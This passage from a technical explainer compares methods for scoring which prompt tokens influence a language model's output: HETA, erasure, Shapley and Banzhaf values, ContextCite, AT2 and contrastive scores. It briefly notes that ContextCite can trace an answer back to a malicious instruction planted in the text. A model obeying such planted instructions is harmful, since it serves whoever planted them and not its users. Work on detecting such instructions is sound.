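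The Scopes are also local measurements. In the two-clue example, every entry of the Jacobian is zero at (1, 1), so all three Scopes would give both clues a score of zero.

### HETA: second-order terms where gradients vanish

Pramanik and colleagues designed HETA for cases where the gradient is zero but a larger change to the input would still alter the output. It combines three measurements for each input token i:

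score of i = M_i × (½ S_i + ½ K_i)

M_i follows attention from the token to the position that makes the prediction. It resembles attention rollout but also accounts for the size of the vectors that attention retrieves, and its values sum to one over the prompt. S_i measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding moves. The full matrix of these second derivatives, the Hessian, is too large to compute, so the method estimates each token's part of it from the Hessian's products with a few random vectors. K_i is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked. The weights of one half are the paper's defaults.

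Curvature helps where a function is level at only one point. At the bottom of a bowl, for example, the slope is zero but any step changes the height. A saturated function is level for some distance around the point, so curvature doesn't help. In the two-clue example, the second derivatives at (1, 1) are also zero. Masking one clue changes nothing, so K is zero too, and HETA gives both clues a score of zero.

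The paper's own example of a vanishing gradient, the function log(1 + exp(z)) for very negative z, has the same difficulty. At z = −5 the slope is 0.0067 and the second derivative is 0.0066, so the curvature is no easier to detect than the slope. When HETA does find a saturated token, the masking term is probably the reason.

Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods on models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. One test perturbs the input according to the influence scores and measures how the model's predictions shift. They report that HETA scored 10.3 and the best of the other methods scored 2.05 when the test used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and text with distracting sentences between related words. Changing settings such as temperature altered HETA's scores by less than 1 per cent and each other method's by more than 2 per cent. Removing any of HETA's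 three parts made the results worse.

Because HETA masks tokens to compute its scores, it has an advantage in a test that perturbs tokens and measures how the prediction changes. The nine methods it was compared with include Integrated Gradients and attention rollout but not AttnLRP or ALTI-Logit, the strongest methods in the comparisons above.

A second test has a more basic problem, because its reported values are too large for the scale that the paper describes. Pramanik and colleagues made 2,000 paragraphs by joining a piece of a story to a science passage that answers a question. They measured how much more of the total score fell on the relevant words of the science passage than on the story. They define the scores in each paragraph to add up to 1, so the measure can't exceed 1, but on GPT-J they report 4.80 for HETA and 3.60 for its best rival. The ranking may still be right.

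HETA also requires a lot of computation, because it needs a masked run for every token in addition to the curvature estimates. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that it uses more time and memory and becomes less efficient on long texts. Their default version approximates the curvature within windows of 512 tokens, and for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model they computed the curvature only in the last six layers.

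## Influence scores from removing or replacing tokens

The most direct way to find out whether a word mattered is to take it out and run the model again. This requires no gradients or attention weights, so it works even for people who can reach a model only through a company's interface. For a prompt x and a token i, the erasure score is

score of i = f(x) − f(x without i)

where f is the chosen output quantity. If f is the log-probability of a whole answer, a score of 0.69 means that removing the token halves the answer's probability, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. With a text-only interface, f has to compare the new answer with the old one, and some of the difference may come from random sampling.

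Scoring every token this way, called leave-one-out, takes one run on the full prompt and one more for each token. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs 2,001 runs, compared with one forward and one backward pass for a gradient. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut for people who have access to the network. Instead of removing a token all at once, the method gradually masks attention to it. A backward pass gives the exact slope of the output with respect to the amount of masking on every token, and further passes in random directions estimate how those slopes change as the masking increases. The algorithm then runs the real deletion for the tokens whose estimates are least certain.

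If the output responds smoothly enough to the dials, the number of runs depends on the accuracy the user wants, not on the length of the prompt. The only test used one prompt with 12 passages, and Liaw and colleagues concede that deleting each passage in turn might be faster at that size.

### What "without" means

The formula doesn't specify what replaces the token. Yin and Neubig set its embedding to zero. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) uses the padding token, a filler that software adds to make texts equally long. Both methods carry the risk, described earlier, that the model reacts to an unfamiliar input.

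Deleting the token avoids strange vectors but can make the text unnatural. For example, deleting the article leaves "Can you stop dog from", and a fall in the probability of "barking" may come partly from the broken grammar. Deletion also moves every later token one position to the left.

Another method is to leave the token in place and block every attention head from attending to it. This keeps the positions intact, but it only works if the token can influence the answer only through attention that can be blocked. *Jevidence* (2026) points out that some layers in Qwen models use linear attention, which uses less compute but has no attention weights to block. A hidden token would still influence the output through those layers, so the paper deletes the text instead.

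Replacing the token with a plausible word keeps the prompt natural, but the score then depends on which word is chosen. Changing "dog" to "puppy" would barely affect "barking", while changing it to "baby" would affect it a lot. A method called ReAgent therefore tries several plausible replacements and combines the results. The user has to choose how many tokens to replace and how often to repeat the test.

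### Averaging over every possible word

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, remove that choice by averaging over the whole vocabulary. Their score for the token at position i is

A_i = log [ P(answer | prompt) / D_i ]

D_i = Σ_w B(w) × P(answer | prompt with w at position i)

D_i is the answer's probability when the reader knows every word of the prompt except the one at position i. B(w) is the model's probability that w is the missing word, given the words on both sides.

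A language model predicts only from left to right, so it doesn't output B(w) directly. Shilpika and colleagues recover it with Bayes' rule:

B(w) ∝ P(w | earlier words) × P(later words of the prompt | earlier words and w)

They compute the right-hand side for every word in the vocabulary and divide by the total, so that the weights add up to one.

Suppose only three words could fill the gap in "Can you stop the ___ from", with invented weights of 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "baby" and 0.2 for "man". Suppose also that the probability of "barking" as the next word is 0.84 with "dog", 0.02 with "baby" and 0.04 with "man" (also invented). Then D is 0.42 + 0.006 + 0.008 = 0.434, and the score of "dog" is log(0.84 / 0.434) = 0.66.

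Now suppose that "dog" were a surprising word in the prompt, with a weight of only 0.05, and that the alternatives gave "barking" an average probability of 0.03. D would be about 0.07 and the score about 2.5. "Dog" would affect the answer about as much as before, but its score would be nearly four times as high because the rest of the prompt no longer implies that word.

These scores have a ceiling for the same reason. The average D always includes the actual word, so A_i can't exceed log(1 / B(actual word)). If the model is 90 per cent sure that "from" comes after "Can you stop the dog", then "from" can't score above 0.11, even if a different word there would make the answer much worse. The score therefore measures what a word adds to the rest of the prompt. This fits Shilpika and colleagues' finding that, in most of the models they tested, the tokens with scores near zero were mostly ones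 that the model could easily guess from context.

A score can also be negative, meaning the answer would be more probable with a typical replacement than with the actual word. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a rambling reply to a prompt with sections labeled "Passage" and "Question", and the second half of the word "Passage" scored below zero. One of the replacements the model preferred was the end of the word "Sentence". When the researchers changed "Passage" to "Sentence", the model answered the question properly.

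The method needs the probabilities of the prompt's own tokens, so a text-only interface isn't enough. It would also take a million model runs for a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, although Shilpika and colleagues suggest reducing this by summing over only the most probable replacements. They report that their score usually matched or beat five other methods on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, but they tested only seven prompts, which is too few to establish a ranking.

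### When either clue would do

All the scores so far change one token at a time, so they fail on the earlier two-clue example, f(a, b) = min(1, a + b), where both clues score zero. Averaging over possible replacement words doesn't help, because the other clue is still in the prompt.

Leave-one-out scores can lead to wrong conclusions about where an answer came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends a leave-one-out method, AttriBoT, to decide whether each passage supports the answer or whether the model relied on knowledge from training. It sets negative scores to zero, converts the rest to shares of the total, and credits a passage if its share is at least average. If no passage has a positive score, the rule attributes everything to the model's own knowledge. But if two passages state the same invented fact, neither may get a positive score, because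 removing one leaves the other in place. The rule would then attribute the answer to the model's own knowledge, even though the model had never seen the fact before.

Shapley values solve the problem by considering every order in which the tokens could be added to the prompt. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For each order, the method starts with an empty prompt, adds the tokens one by one, and records how much each addition changes the output. A token's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders.

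Two clues can be added in only two orders. Adding *a* first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding *b* then changes nothing. In the other order, the contributions are swapped. Each clue's average contribution is 0.5, the same as its Integrated Gradients score.

Write v(S) for the output when only the tokens in the set S are present. Then for a prompt of n tokens,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

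where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out token i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S arrive before i. Within any single order, the changes lead step by step from the empty prompt to the full one, so they add up to v(all tokens) − v(no tokens). The averages must add up to the same total.

The formula requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of a prompt's n tokens, which means about a million runs for 20 tokens and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98. In practice, researchers average over a random sample of token orders. Each order gives one measurement for every token, so 100 orders of a 20-token prompt take about 1,900 runs. In the two-clue example, a single order gives one clue a score of 1 and the other 0, while an average over 100 orders would typically be within 0.05 of the correct 0.5.

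### Words that matter only together

Sometimes the model needs both pieces of information. Suppose that one sentence says Anna's sister is called Ruth, another gives Ruth's birthday, and the question asks when Anna's sister was born. A simple function for the output is f(a, b) = min(a, b), where a and b are each 1 if the corresponding sentence is present and 0 if it is removed. Removing either sentence lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1. The two scores add up to 2, although removing both sentences lowers the output by only 1. The Shapley values are 0.5 each.

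These are the same Shapley values as in the two-clue example, where either clue was enough. Someone who wants to shorten the prompt could safely drop one clue in that case but neither sentence in this one, and the Shapley values give no hint of this. An interaction score does:

interaction = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

It is −1 when either clue is enough and +1 when the model needs both.

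Negation is even harder. Suppose a model labels the review "The film was not bad", and let f be the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative". Suppose f is 1 for the full review, −3 without "not", −1 without "bad" and 0 without either.

| Case | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either clue is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| Both sentences are needed | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 |
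| "not" and "bad" | 4 and 2 | 1.5 and −0.5 | +5 |

Deleting "bad" from this review lowers f by 2, so under leave-one-out the word supports the positive label. Its Shapley value is negative because half of the orders add "bad" before "not", where it lowers f by 3. Both scores are valid, but the leave-one-out score is more useful to someone editing the review because it describes the sentence as it stands.

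Deleting "not" also shows that a grammatical text isn't always a neutral comparison. "The film was bad" is grammatical, but it makes the opposite claim to "The film was not bad." Comparing the two reviews measures the effect of reversing the statement, which is much larger than the effect of leaving it out.

Calculating every interaction quickly becomes impractical, since 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs and far more groups of three. *SPEX* (2025) writes the output as a sum of terms, each for a different group of words, and searches for the few large terms on the assumption that most are close to zero. In sentiment classification and image captioning, *ProxySPEX* (2025) found that about 200 terms often described the model's behaviour about as well as a much larger set. This supports the assumption for these tasks, but 200 terms are still a lot for a person to read.

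### Shapley values for generated text

Shapley values require a number for each subset of the prompt, but a model that writes freely may give a different answer to every subset. Enouen and colleagues treat the tokens as voters who elect an answer. A token gets credit for an answer according to how much adding the token raises that answer's probability. The calculation drops negative contributions, so nobody has to list the possible answers in advance, but the scores no longer add up to the total change.

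Several shortcuts make this feasible for prompts of up to 20,000 tokens. The software scores whole documents first, then the sentences in the high-scoring documents, then the words in the high-scoring sentences. Two documents that state the same fact would split the score for it and could both pass the first step, whereas leave-one-out would give both a score of zero. The software also stores the answers generated so far. Most altered prompts lead to one of these, and the model can check a stored answer in one pass instead of generating it word by word. Enouen and colleagues report that scoring words took minutes instead of hours, and scoring documents took seconds.

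*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) needs only the text of the model's answers. It deletes different combinations of words from the prompt, has the model answer each shortened prompt, and measures each new answer's similarity to the original answer by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. A word's score is the average similarity when it was present in the prompt minus the average when it was absent.

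Enouen and colleagues call their results Shapley values, but their calculation gives equal weight to every subset of tokens, which produces what game theorists call Banzhaf values. Shapley values give equal weight to every order in which tokens can be added. With two interchangeable clues, both methods give each clue 0.5. With ten copies of the same clue, each has a Shapley value of 0.1 but a Banzhaf value of only 1/512, because a copy matters only when the other nine are all missing. Repeating a fact can therefore make it seem unimportant. Enouen and colleagues also tried a version that keeps only 10 per cent of the tokens, which reduces this problem because the other nine copies would all be missing 39 per cent of the time.

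Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested their method, TokenSHAP, by inserting random words into prompts. On average, the original words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words' importance and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should show almost no gap, so noise or the design of the test may account for about half of TokenSHAP's gap.

The sampling experiment is also discouraging for long prompts. The software always includes the runs that delete a single word, and adding other combinations clearly improved accuracy only when the sample covered at least 40 per cent of all subsets, or about 419,000 runs for a 20-word prompt. With fewer runs, the scores stay close to leave-one-out scores and may also miss the influence of repeated clues.

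*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a simpler one that predicts the next token from the most similar stored passages. Computing exact Shapley values for this simpler model takes little computation. These values explain the language model only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

### ContextCite and scores for sentences

Shapley values and similar averages make the problem of unnatural prompts worse. Leave-one-out removes one word from an otherwise intact text, while these methods run the model mostly on fragments such as "stop the from". Removing whole sentences instead of words helps a great deal, because the remaining sentences are still grammatical and there are fewer units to score. But the remaining sentences may still depend on the deleted one. If a prompt says "Ruth moved to Oslo. She works as a nurse there", deleting the first sentence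 removes what "she" and "there" refer to.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score sentences with a surrogate, a simple model that imitates how the language model responds to deletions. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate an answer from the full text and keep it fixed.
2. Delete a random selection of sentences, each with a probability of one half, and record the probability p that the model gives to the original answer. Repeat this with other random selections.
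3. Convert each p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear formula better than a probability does.
4. Fit the formula log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_n v_n, where v_i is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not. The weight w_i is the sentence's score.

The fit uses Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. Lasso can estimate more weights than there are measurements, as long as only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences about Antarctica, while leave-one-out would have taken 99 runs. Two sentences were responsible for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

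Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, which covered questions about single articles, questions that combine several documents, and news summaries. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the original answer's log-probability fell. With only 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient norms and similarity of meaning. By definition, no method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single sentence whose removal lowers the log-probability most. Leave-one-out is weaker at finding the best three or five sentences to remove, because several sentences can support the same answer.

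When a model obeyed a malicious instruction planted in the text, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95 per cent of the time. The method looks for sentences that caused the model to make a statement, whether or not they support it, so it can also find a sentence that the model misread.

A linear formula can't represent clues that interact. Without the log-odds step and the Lasso penalty, the best fit to the two-clue example is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b. This correctly credits both clues, but it predicts 1.25 when both are present and 0.25 when neither is, while the true values are 1 and 0. If both clues are needed, the weights are still 0.5 each, and only the constant changes, to −0.25. Checking the fit on new deletions would reveal the errors in both cases.

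Without the penalty, these weights are Banzhaf values, so they also shrink as a fact is repeated. If ten sentences state the same fact, the chance that at least one of the 32 runs deletes all ten is about 3 per cent. Otherwise, every run includes the fact, and ContextCite can't measure its effect. When documents overlap heavily, it is better to group the repeated passages and delete them together.

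### Learning to predict what deletion would do

ContextCite runs a new set of deletions for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which does the deletions once, on a training set, and learns to predict their effects from attention weights. AT2 gives each attention head a coefficient, then scores a piece of text by adding up the attention it receives from the answer, weighted by these coefficients. Heads that are more useful for predicting the effects of deletion get larger coefficients.

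Training AT2 took 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 runs. Scoring an answer then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass, so after about 2,000 answers AT2 has used less total compute than ContextCite with 32 runs per answer. AT2 performed about as well as a separate surrogate with many deletions, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average of attention weights did badly. It also worked when the text to score was a model's own intermediate reasoning. The coefficients are specific to one language model, and the method needs access to that model's attention weights or the values used to compute them.

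Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, developed a similar approach for models that return only text. They first train a small network to give each pairing of prompt and answer a number called its energy, which is low when the two fit together. The training contrasts real pairs with false ones, such as part of a prompt alongside part of an answer to something else. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen answer sentence by minimising

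energy(selected sentences, answer sentence) − energy(remaining sentences, answer sentence) + penalty for selecting many

The selected sentences should fit the answer, and the rest should not. If two sentences state the same fact, the middle term encourages the network to select both, while the penalty discourages doing so.

Collecting the training data takes 20,000 queries to the language model, and scoring a new prompt takes none. Rezaee and colleagues ran LIME, an older surrogate method, with 1,000 queries per prompt, and calculate that their method and LIME have used the same number of queries after 20 prompts. That number would be 625 prompts for a surrogate that used 32 queries per prompt, as ContextCite can when token probabilities are available.

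To test accuracy, they had Llama-3.1-8B write biographies from lists of facts. They then gave it only the selected facts, or only the remaining ones, and a separate model rated how far each new text implied the original sentence. The table shows the rating with the selected facts minus the rating with the remaining facts, so higher is better. It also shows the same difference for similarity of meaning and for the original sentence's log-probability.

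| Method | Implication | Similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between facts and answer | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The energy-based method comes close to LIME on the first measure, which Rezaee and colleagues consider the most reliable, but is far behind on the other two. On those two, it also does worse than searching for facts that share words with the answer. They attribute this to the measures rewarding copied wording, which is plausible for the log-probability of an exact sentence but less so for similarity of meaning. The method learns mainly from which sentences tend to occur together, and they describe its scores as observational, not causal. For a handful of prompts, deleting the sentences takes less compute and is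 more informative.

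## Explaining why the model chose one word over another

Gradients, relevance propagation and deletion can each explain any number that a model outputs. A contrastive score uses one of these methods to explain the difference between the logits of two tokens, the target that the model produced and a foil that it could have produced instead. If the target is "barking" and the foil is "crying", the score measures how much each word of the prompt raised the logit of "barking" relative to that of "crying".

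### Facts and foils

Yin and Neubig took the idea from the philosopher Peter Lipton, whose paper *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. But every event has many causes. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Lipton gives the example of asking students why their essays are late. The Big Bang is one of the causes, but no tutor would accept it as an explanation.

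Lipton argues that "Why P?" is often short for "Why P rather than Q?", and that the foil Q helps determine which causes explain the fact P. For example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass.

Lipton explains why P happened rather than Q by finding a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. For example, Smith's syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a partial paralysis, as long as Jones didn't have syphilis. If Doe also had syphilis, it can't explain why Smith rather than Doe developed paresis.

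Lipton's *Making a Difference* compares this rule with one from the philosopher David Lewis, who looked for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford, and an invitation from Monash could explain why. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice.

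Contrastive scores for language models are closer to Lewis's rule than to Lipton's. Lipton's rule works best with two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones, and he concedes that it doesn't fit the thermometer, where there is only one. A model's choice of its next word is like the thermometer, with one prompt, one run and two candidates. (Running the model on an edited prompt would supply the second case.)

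The problem of the two invitations therefore also applies to language models. In the prompt "Can you stop the dog and the baby from", "dog" might score +3 for "barking" over "crying" and "baby" might score −3. Someone who saw only the highest score would conclude that "dog" explains the choice, although the two scores cancel exactly. Listing every score with its sign prevents this mistake.

Lipton also explains why foils are useful for finding faults. If a car gives off black smoke, many causes of the smoke also make a car run normally, and removing one might just stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to identify the fault. Similarly, someone who wants to know why a model wrote the wrong name doesn't need a list of the words that made it write a name at all.

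### Turning a plain score into a contrastive one

Yin and Neubig adapted three existing scores. Write z(t) and z(f) for the logits of the target and the foil, g_t and g_f for their gradients at a prompt token, and e for that token's embedding. Then

contrastive gradient norm = sum of the absolute values of the numbers in g_t − g_f

contrastive gradient times input = (g_t − g_f) · e

contrastive erasure = [z(t) − z(f)] on the full prompt − [z(t) − z(f)] without the token

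where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products.

The invented logits from the earlier dog example show how the subtraction works. The middle columns give each candidate's plain erasure score, which is how far its logit falls when the word is blanked.

| Word blanked | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
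| from | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| stop | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The last two columns match the earlier table, and the middle columns show where their values come from. For instance, "Stop" favors "barking" over "walking" both by raising the score of "barking" and by lowering the score of "walking".

The last column alone doesn't show whether a word promoted the target or suppressed the foil. A word that raised "barking" by 10 and "walking" by 8 would also have a contrastive score of 2. To find out, a reader also needs both plain scores.

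Subtracting the plain scores gives the right answer here because erasure is linear in the output it explains:

score for z(t) − z(f) = score for z(t) − score for z(f)

Gradient times input also gives a contrastive score equal to the target's score minus the foil's, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. The same is true of Integrated Gradients and Shapley values if the baseline stays the same. Ferrando and colleagues define the contrastive version of ALTI-Logit by this subtraction. With erasure, additional foils take almost no extra computation, because every run of the model outputs a logit for every token in the vocabulary. With gradients, each additional foil takes another backward pass.

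Norms are not linear. Suppose the gradient at "dog" is (2, 0) for "barking" and (0, 2) for "crying". Both L1 norms are 2, so subtracting them gives 0 and "dog" seems irrelevant. But the gradient of the logit difference is (2, −2), which has an L1 norm of 4. The two gradients differ only in direction, which norms don't measure.

Like the plain norm, the contrastive norm has no sign, so it stays the same if the target and the foil swap places. Yin and Neubig left it out of their user study partly for this reason.

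### What a log-probability score already compares

A score for the target's log-probability also involves a contrast, even though nobody names a foil. The log-probability is

log p(t) = z(t) − log Σ_a exp(z(a))

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. The gradient of the last term is the average of all the tokens' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to one,

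gradient of log p(t) = g_t − Σ_a p(a) g_a = Σ_a p(a) × (g_t − g_a)

Each bracket on the right is the contrast between the target and one token in the vocabulary. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore the average of these contrasts, weighted by each token's probability. The target's contrast with itself is zero, and the weights on the other tokens add up to only 1 − p(t), so scores based on this gradient shrink towards zero as the model becomes certain of the target.

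In the three-word example, "barking" has a probability of 0.844, "crying" 0.114 and "walking" 0.042. If gradient times input gave the same contrasts as the table above, the scores for log-probability would be 0.114 × 3 = 0.34 for "dog", 0.042 × 2 = 0.08 for "stop" and 0 for "from".

Erasure has a similar formula. The inverse of the target's probability, 1/p(t), is the sum of every token's odds against the target. If C_a is the contrastive erasure score with token a as the foil, removing the prompt word multiplies the odds of a against the target by exp(C_a). It follows that

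fall in log p(t) = log Σ_a p(a) × exp(C_a)

For "dog" this is log(0.844 + 0.114 × e³ + 0.042) = 1.16, the same figure as in the earlier table.

The exponential gives much more weight to foils that are very unlikely with the full prompt but would become likely without the word. Suppose that ungrammatical continuations have a total probability of 0.001, and that "from" favours "barking" over each of them by 10. They would add only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the gradient-based score of "from". Its erasure score would be log(0.999 + 0.001 × e¹⁰) = 3.1. So "from" could rank last by one method and first by the other, even though both explain the same log-probability.

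Naming a foil lets the user choose which contrast to explain, instead of weighting the contrast with each alternative by the model's probability for it. This makes little difference when one rival has nearly all the remaining probability, because the log-probability gradient is then almost the same as the contrast with that rival, on a smaller scale. In the example, "crying" has 73 per cent of the probability that "barking" doesn't have, so the scores mostly explain why the model didn't choose "crying". A foil matters more when the alternative the user is interested in is improbable. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1 per cent, the contrast with that answer has a weight of only 0.01 in the log-probability gradient.

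A foil can also isolate one aspect of a choice. In one of Yin and Neubig's examples, a translation model had written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" for "You cannot bring" and then translated "your" as the polite "votre". The plain scores highlighted only English words, which don't indicate how formal to be. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the scores also highlighted the polite French words "Vous" and "pouvez".

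### Tests on grammar

To test whether contrastive scores find the right words, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a dataset of sentence pairs that differ in one word, with only one grammatical sentence in each pair. In the pair "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", the word "Katherine" determines which sentence is grammatical, so a good explanation should rank it highly. The paper reports 12 grammatical patterns, but its results list 11.

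They ran the test on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and on GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion. One of their measures gives 1 if the deciding word has the highest score, ½ if it has the second highest, ⅓ if it has the third, and so on. The table shows this measure's average over the 11 patterns, calculated from the full results.

| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
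|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Random scores got 0.57 on both models, which is high because the prompts are only a few words long. Naming a foil improved all three methods on both models, but only erasure on GPT-Neo improved by more than 0.1. Contrastive gradient times input did no better than chance on GPT-Neo.

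Yin and Neubig found that for most methods, contrast helped more when the deciding word was further from the prediction. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the word "this" rules out "mice" and comes just before the prediction. On sentences of this kind, plain gradient times input on GPT-2 scored 0.98, while the contrastive version scored only 0.51. Plain scores tend to put the most weight on the last word regardless, so their success here was probably luck. When an adjective came between the deciding word and the prediction, as in "those lucky guys", the plain version fell to 0.35 and the contrastive version scored 0.48.

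The test is also well suited to contrastive scores because each target differs from its foil in one grammatical feature, so everything else that affects the choice cancels out. In ordinary text, two candidate words usually differ in several ways.

Ferrando and colleagues repeated the test on six models from the GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM families. They dropped two of the 11 patterns because many of the sentences had two possible deciding words. In "Many people have", for instance, both "many" and "people" indicate a plural verb. All the methods they compared were contrastive, so ALTI-Logit's lead came from how it traces influence, not from the foil. In one example, the subject "report" required "has" rather than "have". Contrastive gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure all failed to single out "report", and their results differed.

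Arras and colleagues also explained logit differences throughout the comparison described earlier, and gradient times input still performed at chance on GPT-2 small. Specifying a foil makes the question more precise, but it can't correct a scoring method that describes the network badly.

Tan and colleagues have since applied contrastive AttnLRP scores to newer models. They asked Qwen3-0.6B for a Shakespearean travel plan without commas, but it wrote a comma where " and" would have followed the instruction. They used " and" as the foil, so a word that favored " and" over the comma should have had a negative score. The word "commas" in the instruction did not have a negative score in this model, but it had a clearly negative one in the larger Qwen3-4B. This suggests that the smaller model gave too little weight to the instruction, which a ranking that ignored whether scores were positive or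 negative would not have shown.

### Scores from changing predictions

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models*, calculate contrasts from the model's probabilities instead of its gradients. A model predicts the next word at every position of the prompt, not only the last. The forward version of their method subtracts the foil's probability from the target's at each position and scores each word by how much that difference changes from the previous position. This requires only one run of the model.

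The forward score of "dog" is only a rough guide to why the model chose "barking" over "crying". It measures how much reading "dog" raises the probability of "barking" relative to "crying" as the next word, but the word after "dog" in the prompt is "from".

The backward version gives the model only the last word of the prompt, then the last two, and so on, and records how each extra word changes the final prediction. Adding words from last to first is one of the many orders that Shapley values average over. If a prompt contains two clues and either is enough for the prediction, the later clue gets all the credit because it is added first. A third version adds the forward and backward scores.

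Feng and colleagues tested these scores on the same 11 BLiMP patterns. They replaced every prompt word with a space, restored the highest-scoring words first, and measured the target's share of the combined probability of the target and foil. The table gives the average share in per cent, where higher is better.

| Method | GPT-2 large | GPT-J 6B | LLaMA2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 64.1 | 64.5 | 59.1 |
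| Integrated Gradients, no foil | 63.7 | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| Contrastive gradient norm | 63.7 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 64.7 | 64.9 | 59.7 |
| Forward | 67.3 | 68.7 | 62.8 |
| Backward | 70.5 | 70.6 | 63.7 |
| Forward plus backward | 70.0 | 71.1 | 65.5 |

The new scores did best, although the backward version has an advantage because, like the test, it runs the model on incomplete prompts. More surprisingly, among the older methods, contrastive gradients did about as well as Integrated Gradients without a foil and attention rollout, which doesn't depend on the output word. There is little sign on this test that naming a foil helped the gradient methods.

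The target and foil can also be groups of words. Feng and colleagues used a list of toxic words as the target and all other words as the foil, on 1,225 prompts known to provoke toxic text. They blanked the top 15 per cent of tokens in each prompt and had GPT-2 continue it. The average toxicity rating was 0.49 with the original prompts and 0.20 with the edited ones. It was 0.24 and 0.26 when they used the two contrastive gradient scores to choose the tokens instead.

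### Which alternative did a word rule out?

Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, fixed the foil and ranked the words, and they also fixed one feature of the input and ranked the foils. In the dog example, the second method would show that "dog" rules out "crying" but not "walking".

They studied classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. The last layer multiplies an internal vector h by a list of weights for each label to get that label's logit. If w_fact and w_foil are the weights for the two labels, define

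u = w_fact − w_foil

The logit difference is then u · h. Any part of h at right angles to u raises both logits equally, so Jacovi and colleagues remove it by projecting h onto u. To measure a feature's effect, they compute

p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil))

before and after removing the feature, and take the difference. This fraction depends only on the logit difference, which the projection leaves unchanged. Anyone who has the two logits can therefore get the same measurement without the projection.

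One of the classifiers that Jacovi and colleagues studied predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Earlier research had found that such classifiers tend to predict "entailment" when all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. When Jacovi and colleagues removed the information about this overlap from the internal vector, the fraction for entailment fell by 0.433 with "neutral" as the foil, but by only 0.006 with "contradiction" as the foil.

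The classifier therefore used overlap to recognize that a pair wasn't neutral, but hardly at all to separate entailment from contradiction. A single score for "entailment" would not have revealed this. The cause is probably the training data, in which few neutral pairs but many contradictory pairs have complete overlap. The removal method deletes only information that a linear formula can extract from the vector, so the classifier could have used overlap in other ways in earlier layers.

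### Do contrastive scores help people predict the model?

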